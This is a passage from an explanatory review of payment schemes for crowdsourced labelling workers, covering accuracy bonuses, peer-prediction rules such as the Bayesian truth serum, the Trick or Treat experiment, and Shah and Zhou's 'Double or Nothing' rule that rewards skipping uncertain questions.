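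Time is also an imperfect measure of effort. A proofreader who finds more typos spends longer typing them in, so some of the relationship between time and quality may come from filling in the form rather than from careful reading. Differences in skill can hide a real benefit from effort, because the best workers may also be the fastest. A pilot at a low fixed rate can only reveal kinds of effort that workers already make at that rate. If nobody sorting dogs into 120 breeds looks up a breed for a few cents, the pilot won't show that looking it up would help.

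### A formula for the worker's choice

Ho and colleagues summarise their account in a formula for how much a worker expects to gain from doing a task at a given level of quality:

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

- q is the quality of the work the worker decides to produce, and U(q) is what they expect to gain from it.
- p is the base pay and b is the bonus.
- Pr(base | q) is the worker's own estimate of the chance that the requester will approve work of that quality.
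- Pr(bonus | q) is the worker's own estimate of the chance that it will earn the bonus.
- c(q) is the cost to the worker of producing it, in time and effort.

The worker chooses the quality with the highest U(q). In the standard principal-agent model, the worker is certain of the base pay, so raising it doesn't affect quality. Here the worker thinks poor work might be rejected, so higher base pay gives them more reason to avoid rejection. The cost can also be negative if the worker enjoys doing the job well.

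To see how the size of the bonus matters, suppose a worker can do a task quickly or carefully. Quick work takes 20 cents' worth of effort and careful work takes 50 cents' worth. The worker expects the requester to approve quick work 70% of the time and careful work every time. They also think quick work has a 10% chance of earning the bonus and careful work a 70% chance. The table gives their expected gain under different offers.

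| Offer | Gain from quick work | Gain from careful work | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents, no bonus | 15.0 cents | 0.0 cents | Quick |
| 50 cents, 5-cent bonus | 15.5 cents | 3.5 cents | Quick |
| 50 cents, 50-cent bonus | 20.0 cents | 35.0 cents | Careful |
| 50 cents, $1 bonus | 25.0 cents | 70.0 cents | Careful |
| $1.50, no bonus | 85.0 cents | 100.0 cents | Careful |

The worker values the extra effort of careful work at 30 cents. Care raises the chance of getting the base pay by 30 percentage points, which is worth 15 cents, so the bonus has to make up the other 15. Since care raises the chance of earning the bonus by 60 points, the bonus has to be more than 25 cents. A five-cent bonus is therefore too small to make this worker take care. Raising the bonus further above 25 cents doesn't change this worker's choice, though it may persuade others who find careful work harder.

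The example can also explain why bonuses sometimes fail to raise quality. If careful work cost only 10 cents more than quick work, the worker would be careful without a bonus, which may be what happened with the easy handwriting. No bonus would help if care did not raise the chance of earning it, either because the task was too hard, as with an unintelligible accent, or because the bar was so low that quick work cleared it.

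The formula is better at organising the results than at predicting them. It depends on workers' beliefs and how burdensome they find the effort, which a requester can't observe and Ho and colleagues did not measure, so it can fit almost any pattern after the fact. It also assumes that people compare the gains sensibly, and leaves out the possibility that a tiny bonus makes them less willing to try. Gneezy and Rustichini found that effect among students answering IQ test questions, who did worse with a very small bonus for correct answers than with no bonus, but better with a larger one.

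### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before 2015, experiments with accuracy bonuses on Mechanical Turk gave contradictory results. Harris (2011) asked workers to rate how well 48 résumés fitted various management jobs and compared their ratings with a recruiter's. Workers earned six cents a rating, and some could earn another six whenever they matched the recruiter. On a combined measure of how many suitable candidates workers found and how many of their choices were right, the score was 0.38 without a bonus and 0.63 with one. Workers offered the bonus also spent longer on each résumé. But they knew an expert had already rated the same résumés, so they may have been more careful because they expected to be checked, regardless of the money. Shaw, Horton and Chen saw little benefit from a three-cent bonus on base pay of 30 cents.

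Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, offered bonuses of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents on top of a one-cent base payment. Some workers had three minutes to click a moving button more than 400 times. Others had to find five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus had no significant effect on how well workers did either task, or on how long they spent looking for differences.

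Ho and colleagues think the size of the bonus relative to the base pay can reconcile these studies. A three-cent bonus on 30 cents of base pay is only 10%, the same proportion as the five-cent bonus that did little for proofreading. Harris's bonus was as large as the base pay, and it helped. Yin and colleagues' smallest bonus was four times the base pay, so it may already have drawn out as much effort as workers were willing to give, leaving larger bonuses with no further effect. Yin and colleagues had no group without a bonus, so they could not tell whether four cents was better than nothing.

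The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula, in which the bonus has to outweigh the effort, whatever the base pay. Four cents for three minutes of fast clicking is less than the five cents that failed to motivate proofreaders. It would work only if workers judge a bonus against the pay they are used to, or if people who accept a one-cent task need little money to try harder. It is also possible that none of Yin and colleagues' bonuses had any effect. The average worker missed the target in both tasks, so many may have found the bonus too hard to earn.

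Yin and colleagues found that workers respond to a change in the bonus. Each worker did two tasks in a row, and some were offered a different bonus for the second. On the button task, workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 49 more clicks between the two tasks than workers whose bonus stayed at 4 cents. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents lost 64 clicks on the button task and found 0.76 fewer differences on the picture task, compared with workers who kept the 32-cent bonus.

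Yin and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. They argue that the first bonus sets workers' idea of a fair price, so workers try harder if the second bonus is higher and less hard if it is lower. The experiment may overstate how much this matters in an ordinary job, because the researchers explained each bonus immediately before the task and dropped anyone who could not say afterwards whether it had changed. The results therefore cover only workers who had noticed. The findings still give requesters a reason to avoid starting with a generous bonus and cutting it later.

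### When the worker can copy an AI

An accuracy bonus rewards a correct answer whatever its source, so it may not make workers think harder if they can get a fairly good answer from an AI system without effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) works out when a rational worker would accept the AI's answer. With a reward for being right and no penalty for being wrong, they would accept it unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of effort divided by the reward. If a correct answer earns six pence and the effort of thinking is equivalent to losing one penny, the gap has to be at least 17 percentage points. A rational worker who would be right 85% of the time would therefore copy an AI that is right 70% of the time.

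Holstein and colleagues tested three payment schemes with 180 people who classified 30 distorted photographs with advice from an AI. Everyone could earn up to £1.80. One group got six pence for each correct answer. A second got three pence, plus another three if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. A third also got three pence and could earn six more for solving a problem themselves, but only when the AI was not confident in its answer.

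The targeted bonus made people less likely to follow the AI when they would have done better alone, and improved the accuracy of the final decisions. The bonus that applied to every photograph encouraged people to pursue the reward at the expense of accuracy. The amounts help explain why. If the AI is right 90% of the time on a photograph and the worker 50%, accepting the AI's answer earns 2.7 pence on average and solving the problem alone earns 3 pence, before counting the effort, so the scheme pays workers more for choosing the less accurate option.

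This is difficult to apply to ordinary labelling. Holstein and colleagues supplied the AI, so they knew its confidence in each answer and whether people had chosen to use it. A requester doesn't have this information when workers consult a chatbot in another window. Requesters could pay more for correct answers to gold questions that common AI models get wrong, but they would have to find such questions and keep replacing them as the models improve.

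### How researchers choose and report bonuses

Researchers who study how people make decisions with AI face the same choices about pay as those who run labelling jobs, and many use the same platforms. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed how participants were paid in 97 such studies published up to November 2023. Of these, 83 reported base pay and 52 reported a bonus, most often for performance. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb and seldom explained them. Only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results, and only five discussed how the researchers had explained the pay to participants. Eight did not mention incentives.

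These omissions make it hard to compare results. As the proofreading experiments showed, two studies can both offer "a bonus for accuracy" and get different results because one offered five cents and the other a dollar, or because one stated the target as a number and the other as a percentage. In one study that Kaur and colleagues describe, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 and then paid everyone. A reader who saw only the final payments would not know that participants had been competing for the money.

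Kaur and colleagues propose a procedure in which researchers decide what behaviour they want to encourage, set the base pay, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of the pay, and consider how the pay may have affected the results. They also provide a template for reporting these decisions. The advice is sensible, but they have not tested whether following it improves the data, and they acknowledge that they did not study when incentives have more or less effect. Ho and colleagues' plot of time against quality would help researchers design the bonus, because it gives some evidence of whether a bonus could improve the work.

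The procedure is also meant for tasks without a correct answer. Kaur and colleagues apply it to a study of how people judge the harm done when a machine wrongly classifies hate speech. Rewarding particular answers would undermine a study of people's own judgements, so they suggest a flat bonus for passing questions that check whether participants understood the task. This gives participants a reason to read the instructions, but not to think carefully about their judgements, because there is no answer key to check them against.

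## Paying workers for agreeing with one another

An accuracy bonus requires an answer key, and many labelling tasks don't have one. A requester can instead pay workers for agreeing with one another, in the hope that careful people will notice the same things. Shaw, Horton and Chen tried this in 2011 in an experiment comparing fourteen ways of motivating workers on a single task. The schemes that helped offered money and made workers think about how other people would answer.

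### Fourteen schemes on one task

Workers did content analysis, which involves reading material and classifying what is in it. They did better than chance overall, though their accuracy varied a good deal with the difficulty of the question. Some of the incentive schemes were social and others financial. Four of the financial schemes tied a three-cent payment to performance. The researchers judged performance either objectively or by agreement with other workers, and described the payment as either a reward for good work or a punishment for bad work. Ho and colleagues report that, of these four schemes, only punishing workers who disagreed with others made a significant difference.

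Punishing disagreement worked and rewarding agreement did not, even though the two can result in the same pay. Workers may dislike losing three cents more than they like gaining three. The result could also be luck, because at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher who compares fourteen useless schemes with a control group has about an even chance of seeing at least one appear to work.

Ho and colleagues counted only the four performance payments, but another scheme, based on a rule called the Bayesian truth serum, also did well. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 payment rules for answers that nobody can check. He reports that workers under this scheme were more accurate than workers paid by a conventional accuracy score, a highly significant difference.

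### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. The rule then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = log(share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% of workers call a comment abusive and the average prediction for that answer was 25%. Each worker who chose "abusive" scores log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. If the average prediction for "acceptable" was 75%, each worker who chose it scores log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions, which gives workers a reason to take the second question seriously.

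The rule relies on people treating their own reaction as evidence of how others will react. Suppose workers who find the comment abusive expect 50% of people to agree with them, while workers who find it acceptable expect only 30% to call it abusive. The average prediction for "abusive" will fall between 30% and 50%. This is lower than the first group expects, so they think "abusive" will be surprisingly common. The second group expects 70% to say "acceptable", which is higher than the average prediction for that label, so they think "acceptable" will be surprisingly common. Each group therefore expects to earn most by answering honestly, including the one in the minority.

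This argument assumes that people start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since seen. Lehmann points to public datasets in which people's starting beliefs are often very different. The original version also needs many people to answer every question, which is expensive for a requester who normally buys three or five labels per item. Researchers have since adapted it to smaller groups.

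The experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen is weak evidence for the formula itself. They told workers that honest answers would earn the most but, like most researchers who have tried the formula, did not explain how it worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", since people may become more careful simply because they think the requester can tell when they are lying. If so, the requester could make the same claim without using the formula.

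The claim often changes behaviour. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec, which Lehmann describes, people said which names they recognised from a list that included made-up ones. Those told that honesty would pay claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up names, even when they also earned a little for every name they said they knew. In another experiment, people who had to give up real money donated 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would donate said 77%, but those who had heard the claim said 47%. In another study, however, people who heard the claim answered questions about their own health, well-being and language skills no differently from people on a flat fee.

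One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments tested the rule without the claim. People saw their score change after each question and had to work out for themselves what raised it. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, which suggests that people can learn to be more careful from the scores alone.

A requester who relies only on the claim that honesty pays best risks losing workers' trust, because the claim may be false. It is true only if other people are honest and the payment rule's assumptions hold, and no requester can guarantee either.

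### Why matching is a weak basis for pay

A much simpler scheme pays two workers whenever they give the same answer. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a computer game that collected image labels. Two players saw the same picture and earned points when their descriptions matched. To make cheating harder, the game banned some words and paired players at random for each picture.

In ordinary labelling, matching pays carelessness better than care. Suppose two honest workers answer yes-or-no questions, each with 80% accuracy and independent errors. They match when both are right or both are wrong:

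0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

They therefore earn the reward 68% of the time. Two workers who answer "yes" to everything earn it every time, without having to look at the items.

Paying workers to match can also discourage honesty when nobody is colluding. Suppose 10% of comments are abusive and workers are 80% accurate on both kinds. A worker who thinks a comment is abusive has only a 31% chance of being right, so the chance that another honest worker will also say "abusive" is only about 38%. The worker would match 62% of the time by saying "acceptable", so the pay encourages them to hide the abuse they think they have found. Lehmann describes the same problem with expert knowledge. A worker who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other worker probably won't know the species.

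The requester loses most on unusual items. Agreement is high partly because workers have stopped reporting anything that others might miss.

### Subtracting the matches that come from habit

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a repair in 2013 that compares workers over several items. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, explain it and extend it to questions with more than two answers. Peer prediction is the general name for rules that pay workers by comparing their answers with other workers' answers, without an answer key. This version works as follows:

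- The worker earns one point if their answer to an item matches another worker's answer to the same item.
- The worker loses one point if their answer to a second item matches the other worker's answer to a third.

Workers don't know which items count for the reward and which for the penalty. Two workers who always say "yes" match on different items as often as on the same one, so they gain nothing. Honest workers match more often on the same item than on different ones, because both respond to its content. The expected score is the agreement rate minus the rate of chance agreement, which is the numerator of kappa.

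The table shows what two workers would score under different strategies if the correct answer is "yes" for half the items.

| What both workers do | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly, with 80% accuracy | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Toss a coin for each item | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |
| Give the opposite of their honest answer | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
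| Copy the same chatbot, which says "yes" half the time | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

For yes-or-no questions, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no strategy pays more than honesty, and that the only other strategy that pays as much is for everyone to swap "yes" and "no". Workers are unlikely to do this by accident, and a requester could spot it with a few gold questions. The result holds with as few as two workers and three items, and the requester doesn't have to know in advance how common each answer is.

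The last row of the table falls outside the proof, which assumes that workers can learn about an item only by looking at it properly. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that workers can earn more by coordinating on some other source of information than by answering honestly. That source could be a chatbot, or just the presence of a swear word. If all workers call a comment abusive whenever it contains one, they will agree perfectly without reading any comment to the end. One suggested remedy is to check a random sample of answers against the truth.

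Shared mistakes cause a similar problem. Suppose a worker's peers count motor scooters as bicycles and make no other errors, so they see a "bicycle" in 70 of the 100 photographs described earlier. A worker who makes the same mistake matches them on every photograph, compared with 58% of the time when the answers are for different photographs, and scores 0.42. A worker who correctly leaves out the scooters matches them on 70 photographs, compared with 46% of the time for different photographs, and scores 0.24. The rule corrects for chance agreement, but it still rewards reliability rather than validity.

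The reward for care also shrinks when one answer is rare. If only 10% of comments are abusive and workers are 80% accurate, two workers still match on 68% of the comments they both label, but their labels for different comments now match about 62% of the time. Honest workers then score an average of 0.06 instead of 0.18. To keep the same incentive, a requester would have to pay almost three times as much per point, and the rare label is probably the one they care about.

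A worker's actual score can also be far from the average. On balanced items, an honest worker with 80% accuracy would score zero or less over 20 scored items about 15% of the time, if the comparisons are independent. Paying that worker nothing because of what strangers said about other photographs would be hard to justify. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several such rules on three million grades that students on edX, an online course platform, had given to one another's work. They compared how much the scores varied, partly because this affects fairness.

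Grades need a different version of the rule because neighbouring grades tend to go together. One honest student may give an essay four points and another five, and a rule that pays only for exact matches would treat that as a failure. Shnayder and colleagues therefore count a pair of answers as agreement if it occurs more often than chance would produce:

P(first worker says i, second says j) − P(first says i) × P(second says j) > 0

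Under this rule, workers cannot earn more than they would by answering honestly, and they earn less if they answer without looking at the item. The guarantee is slightly weaker than for yes-or-no questions, because some other strategies that involve looking at the item may pay equally well. The requester must also know which answers tend to occur together, or estimate this from a large number of items.

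### Trick or treat

These proofs assume that workers are rational. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested how real workers behave in a peer-prediction game on Mechanical Turk. The game used an older kind of rule, applied to one item at a time, and the analysis covered games played by 1,856 people.

Players imagined they were children trick-or-treating. A group visited one of two houses, chosen at random, without knowing which. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and gummy bears the rest, and the other gave out M&M's 70% of the time. Each player secretly received one candy and then told a clown which kind. The clown could not check, and paid each player according to what everyone claimed. The candy represents a worker's honest impression of an item, and the claim represents the label they submit.

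A player who got M&M's could infer that the group was probably at the second house, which made the chance that any other player also had M&M's about 59%. For a player with gummy bears it was about 34%. The researchers set the payments so that, given these odds, honesty was the best choice for anyone who expected the others to be honest. In the first version, each player's pay depended on one other player, chosen at random:

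- If both claimed M&M's, the player earned $1.50.
- If both claimed gummy bears, the player earned $1.20.
- A player who claimed gummy bears when the other claimed M&M's earned 30 cents.
- A player who claimed M&M's when the other claimed gummy bears earned 10 cents.

If everyone else was honest, a player with M&M's would expect about 92 cents for telling the truth and 67 cents for lying. Universal honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But everyone claiming M&M's every time is also an equilibrium, and it pays each player $1.50 a round, compared with an average of 91 cents for universal honesty.

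The players were American workers who had passed a quiz on the rules. They received $1.00 for taking part plus their average winnings per round. They stayed with the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier claims, but could not talk to one another.

Gao and colleagues tried four peer-prediction rules and a fixed payment. The second rule paid $1.50 for a match on either candy, which they hoped would make it harder for players to settle on one. The third and fourth rules used groups of four and based each player's pay on all the others' claims. Under the third, a player in a unanimous group could always earn more by making a different claim. Under the fourth, players earned only 15 cents if their claims were unanimous, but an average of 50 cents if everyone was honest.

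| Payment rule | Players per game | Games | Players who were honest | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, M&M's most | 3 | 103 | About 15% throughout | 5% at most |
| Matching pays equally for both candies | 3 | 104 | 32% at the start | Under 4% |
| Unanimous claims are unstable | 4 | 103 | 20% throughout | None |
| Unanimous claims pay very little | 4 | 103 | 16% throughout | None |
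| Fixed 90 cents a round | 1 | 411 | About two-thirds throughout | Not applicable |

Under the first rule, players discovered the $1.50 strategy quickly. The share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and average winnings reached $1.13 a round, compared with 91 cents for honesty. Players still coordinated when the payments for the two candies were equal. By the end, 36% of those games had settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some players said afterwards that they chose them for that reason.

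The third and fourth rules mostly prevented groups from settling on one candy, but they did not make players honest. More than half the players under the third rule mixed their claims almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do. Under the fourth rule, 26% of players were always claiming M&M's by the end, although this strategy paid very little if everyone followed it.

Players could not announce their strategies, so the researchers used a statistical model to infer them from each player's candies and claims. A simpler method based on consistent runs of claims gave almost the same results for the pure strategies, so the findings do not depend much on the model.

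Players were far more honest under the fixed payment than under any of the four rules. Gao and colleagues suggest that telling the truth is the easiest option when the payment is constant, whereas a table of payments encourages people to look for a better strategy. But players on fixed pay were also alone and never saw other people's claims, so they had nobody to imitate. Some of the gap may come from playing in a group rather than from the payment rules.

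### What theorists say in reply

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, raise two objections to the experiment. Reporting a candy takes no effort, so the payments had no laziness to overcome. Players were also told only what each combination of claims would pay, while a real requester would tell workers that honesty is a good strategy if others are honest too. Lehmann adds that players could learn to coordinate over many rounds with the same partners, which a requester could prevent. Gao and colleagues themselves propose testing the rule with new partners in every round.

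Changing partners helps less if workers can coordinate elsewhere. Gao and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers were constantly in touch through online forums. Even workers who are never paired with each other more than once could read a post saying that answering "yes" always pays.

Kong and colleagues also offer a mathematical solution. In the original form of peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, each answer counts as a bet on what another person will say. In the candy game, claiming M&M's would count as predicting a 59% chance that another player claims M&M's, and claiming gummy bears as predicting a 34% chance that the other player claims M&M's. Many payment formulas make honesty an equilibrium. Kong and colleagues show how to choose a formula and modify the rule so that, for questions with two answers, honesty pays more than every other equilibrium.

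The solution works only if the requester knows how common each answer is and how strongly workers' impressions are correlated, which is hard to know before the data is labelled. One answer must also be more common than the other, because otherwise the requester could not tell honest workers from workers who all gave the opposite of their honest answer.

Even with those conditions met, workers have to find the honest equilibrium and prefer it, and they may not. Under Gao and colleagues' fourth rule, universal honesty paid more than three times as much as unanimous claims, yet no game ended with everyone honest. This was not a full test of the theorists' idea, though, because players had no reason to think that honesty was the most profitable choice. They averaged 57 cents a round, seven cents more than universal honesty would have paid. For example, if three players claimed M&M's and one claimed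 gummy bears, the three earned $1.50 each. That split isn't an equilibrium, because the fourth player earned only ten cents and would have done slightly better by joining the others.

### Tests of the newer rules on people

Researchers have tested few of the newer rules on people. Lehmann describes two studies of the peer truth serum, a rule designed so that honesty is the highest-paying equilibrium. In one, students graded one another's work in a real class. In the other, online workers reported information about themselves. Data quality improved slightly but significantly in both. The researchers explained the rule's basic features and tested participants' comprehension, but it is unclear how well participants understood the rule.

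Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran the most informative test for labelling, using a related rule called peer betting, in which people in effect bet on what others will answer. Participants had to identify the correct one of two boxes of coloured marbles. They could draw a marble from the correct box as a clue, but had to do an extra, unpaid task for each draw. The researchers explained the payments in full and did not suggest that honesty was best. People who bet on their peers' answers did more of the extra tasks than people on a fixed payment, though fewer than people who bet on the correct answer. Doing the extra work also made their answers more accurate.

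This fits with Gao and colleagues' suggestion that peer prediction suits tasks where an honest answer takes effort. The payments in the marble experiment gave people a reason to work for the answer, whereas players in the candy game already had it and were given a reason to misreport it. A requester whose workers skim long documents is closer to the marble experiment. If the workers only need to judge something at a glance, the task is closer to the candy game, and a fixed payment is probably better.

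The evidence for peer betting is still limited. In a second study, peer betting reduced people's self-reported understanding of the task. In a separate experiment, a very similar rule called a Bayesian market made no difference to honesty compared with fixed pay.

Some results from forecasting are also encouraging. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of an event, and found that the two performed similarly on an online polling platform. Lehmann also describes a trial in which 1,284 people recruited through Prolific made forecasts. Those who earned more for matching a panel of highly skilled forecasters were more accurate than those on fixed pay, and about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the actual outcome. They had good reason to expect the panel to be right, so the best way to match it was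 to try to be right themselves. Workers who are matched with one another may not be as confident that the others will be right.

Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any of these rules yet. Most are so complicated that people can't see how their answers affect their pay, so the rules can't influence them as intended. Fixed pay also works better than the theory assumes, because many people answer honestly even when their pay doesn't depend on it.

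### When honest people disagree

All these rules work only if honest workers resemble one another in some way. This holds when they label a photograph of a bicycle, but it may not hold for preference labels, because two careful raters can disagree about which output is better without either being wrong.

Disagreement makes the reward for honesty much smaller. Suppose 60% of people prefer one output in each pair, and the requester shuffles the order so that raters pick the first and second equally often. Two honest raters then match 52% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Subtracting the 50% match rate across different pairs leaves honest raters with a score of only 0.02. The requester would have to pay nine times as much per point to give raters the same incentive as in the earlier example with 80% accuracy.

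A rater with unusual tastes can earn less by answering honestly. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the longer answer in every pair, and one rater prefers the shorter. This rater matches a peer 30% of the time when answering honestly, which scores 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, but would score 0.20 by always choosing the longer answer. Raters who understand this will report the majority's taste instead of their own, and the labels will exaggerate how popular long answers are. A reward model trained on those labels would learn the exaggerated preference.

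The usual proofs exclude such cases by assuming that anyone who has a certain reaction to an item becomes more confident that others will share it. This assumption is reasonable if a rater is unsure how popular an output will be, because their own reaction is useful evidence, but it fails if they already know their taste is unusual. Shnayder and colleagues' rule can still work when there are some differences between workers, but a requester would have to find out whether raters differ by more than the rule allows.

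The Bayesian truth serum treats minority opinions more fairly, because a rare choice can still be more common than people predicted. But if everyone knows that 70% of raters prefer longer answers, neither choice is surprising and both score zero. Raters with unusual tastes no longer lose by being honest, but nobody gains by reading carefully. The method would also require many raters to judge each pair and predict the others' choices, which would greatly increase the cost.

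A requester could instead match raters only with people who share their tastes, but to find those people, the requester would first need preference labels from raters who had no reason to imitate the majority. Theorists have begun to study how to elicit comparison data as a separate problem, for instance in Chen, Feng and Yu's *Carrot and Stick* (2024).

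## Payment rules that reward honesty about uncertainty

A worker who cannot tell whether a photograph shows a bicycle will usually guess, because most payment schemes give them no reason to admit they don't know. The requester then cannot distinguish the guess from a confident label.

Peer prediction is meant to discourage guessing when the requester has no answer key. When the requester knows some of the answers, Lehmann recommends paying workers by comparing their answers with the known ones, because a worker's best choice then doesn't depend on what other workers do. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed such a payment rule. It uses gold questions to reward workers for answering when they are fairly sure and skipping when they are not.

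### Doubling ten cents

Suppose each question has an "I'm not sure" button next to the usual answers, and the requester hides three gold questions among the rest. The worker starts with a bonus of 10 cents. On the gold questions, each correct answer doubles the bonus, each "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer cuts it to the minimum, which is zero in this example.

| Result on the three gold questions | Bonus |
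|---|---|
| Three right | 80 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 40 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 20 cents |
| Three skipped | 10 cents |
| Any wrong | Nothing |

Suppose the worker's other gold answers have brought the bonus to 20 cents, with one gold question left. Skipping it keeps the 20 cents. Answering it brings 40 cents if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. A worker who is 60% sure would average 24 cents by answering, so they should answer. One who is 40% sure would average 16 cents, so they should skip. In general, a worker with a bonus of x and a confidence of p does better by answering when

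p × 2x > x

which is true only if p is more than 50%. Because x cancels out, the decision is the same however the other questions went. The worker doesn't know which questions are gold, but their choice affects the bonus only if the question is one of them, so they should treat every question as if it counted.

A requester can choose a different threshold, T. If no gold answer is wrong, the payment is

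minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^(G − C)

where G is the number of gold questions and C is the number the worker got right. If any gold answer is wrong, the worker gets the minimum. In the example, two right answers and one skip give 80 × (1/2)^1 = 40 cents. Each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, so a requester who wants answers only from workers who are at least two-thirds sure would raise the bonus by half each time instead of doubling it.

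### Why one mistake costs the whole bonus

Under Shah and Zhou's rule, a single error wipes out the bonus, but they started from a much milder condition, which they call "no free lunch". It requires that workers who answer at least one gold question, and get every one they answer wrong, receive only the minimum payment. Shah and Zhou proved that theirs is the only rule that meets this condition and also always makes it best for workers to answer when their confidence is above the threshold and skip when it is below.

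The proof is easiest to follow with a minimum of zero:

1. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must expect the same pay from answering as from skipping. Otherwise, someone slightly above or below the threshold would have a reason to do the wrong thing. So T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = (pay if skipped), whatever happened on the other gold questions.
2. If a worker gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest, no free lunch sets their pay at zero. Now suppose they answer one of the skipped questions. By step 1, their pay if right and their pay if wrong must average out to zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating the argument for the other skipped questions shows that any error brings the pay to zero.
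3. If a worker has made no errors, the "pay if wrong" in step 1 is zero, so the pay for a right answer is the pay for a skip divided by T. This gives the multiplication rule, and the maximum payment fixes the starting amount.

The result restricts requesters only if they keep the no-free-lunch condition. Shah and Zhou describe a rule without it that adds up separate payments for each gold question. With a maximum of 80 cents and a threshold of 50%, it would pay about 27 cents for a right answer, 13 for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. Workers would still do best to answer only when they were more than 50% sure. But a worker with one wrong answer and two skips would earn 27 cents, which breaks the condition.

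The two rules treat careless workers very differently.

| Worker | Average bonus, doubling rule | Average bonus, additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything, right 80% of the time | 41 cents | 64 cents |
| Answers yes-or-no questions at random | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Skips everything | 10 cents | 40 cents |

Under the doubling rule, the accurate worker earns about four times as much as the guesser, compared with 1.6 times under the additive rule. Shah and Zhou also proved that, for a given maximum payment, no other rule that rewards skipping at the right times pays random guessers less. The requester must still pay something to people who skip every question, because otherwise a worker who was unsure about everything would have to guess at least once to have any chance of a bonus.

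However, good workers often lose the bonus under the doubling rule. The worker who is right 80% of the time gets nothing in 49% of cases, compared with fewer than 1% under the additive rule. With seven gold questions, which Shah and Zhou used in one of their experiments, that worker would get nothing in 79% of cases under the doubling rule.

This could make workers too cautious. Suppose a worker feels that four times as much money is only twice as good. They would need to be about 71% sure of an answer, rather than 50%, before they would risk the bonus for a chance to double it. Shah and Zhou show how to correct for this, but the requester would need to know how the worker feels about risk. For this worker, each right answer would have to quadruple the bonus. Shah and Zhou think the problem is minor because workers do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon average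 out. That is more convincing for full-time workers than for someone who does one task.

### Nine tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested the rule in 2013 on nine tasks. For each task, they sought 35 workers for each of three payment schemes, or 945 worker-tasks in all. The first scheme had no skip button and paid a fixed amount for each correct gold answer. The second added the skip button and the multiplying bonus. Under the third, workers also reported how sure they were of each answer, which affected their bonus. All workers also received a few cents for taking part.

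The table gives the design of the first two schemes, with the highest bonuses worked out from the published payment terms.

| Task | Questions | Gold questions | Confidence needed to answer | Highest bonus without skipping | Highest bonus with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the Golden Gate Bridge | 21 | 3 | 67% | 15 cents | 20 cents |
| Copying licence plates | 18 | 4 | 33% | 40 cents | 50 cents |
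| Naming dog breeds | 85 | 7 | 50% | 56 cents | 100 cents |
| Identifying heads of countries | 20 | 4 | 33% | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| Placing flags by continent | 126 | 8 | 50% | 32 cents | 51 cents |
| Distinguishing textures | 24 | 4 | 50% | 40 cents | 50 cents |
| Reading a blurry film certificate | 11 | 2 | 33% | 40 cents | 50 cents |
| Reading a blurry play script | 12 | 2 | 33% | 40 cents | 50 cents |
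| Transcribing audio clips | 10 | 2 | 33% | 40 cents | 50 cents |

Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered. Shah and Zhou report that total spending was similar under the three schemes, and in most cases lower with the new ones. Workers who commented on the tasks gave positive feedback.

When workers skip questions they would have guessed, the remaining answers are more accurate but fewer, even if nobody works more carefully. Shah and Zhou therefore compared the final labels on the five multiple-choice tasks, repeatedly drawing groups of three to eleven workers and taking a majority vote. The skip scheme gave fewer wrong labels in most cases and often cut the error rate by half or more.

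A majority vote can be more accurate with fewer answers, because workers who guess can outvote a worker who knows. Suppose one worker knows whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge and two others toss a coin. The majority is right only 75% of the time, because both guessers are wrong in the other 25%. If the guessers skip the question, the one remaining answer is always right.

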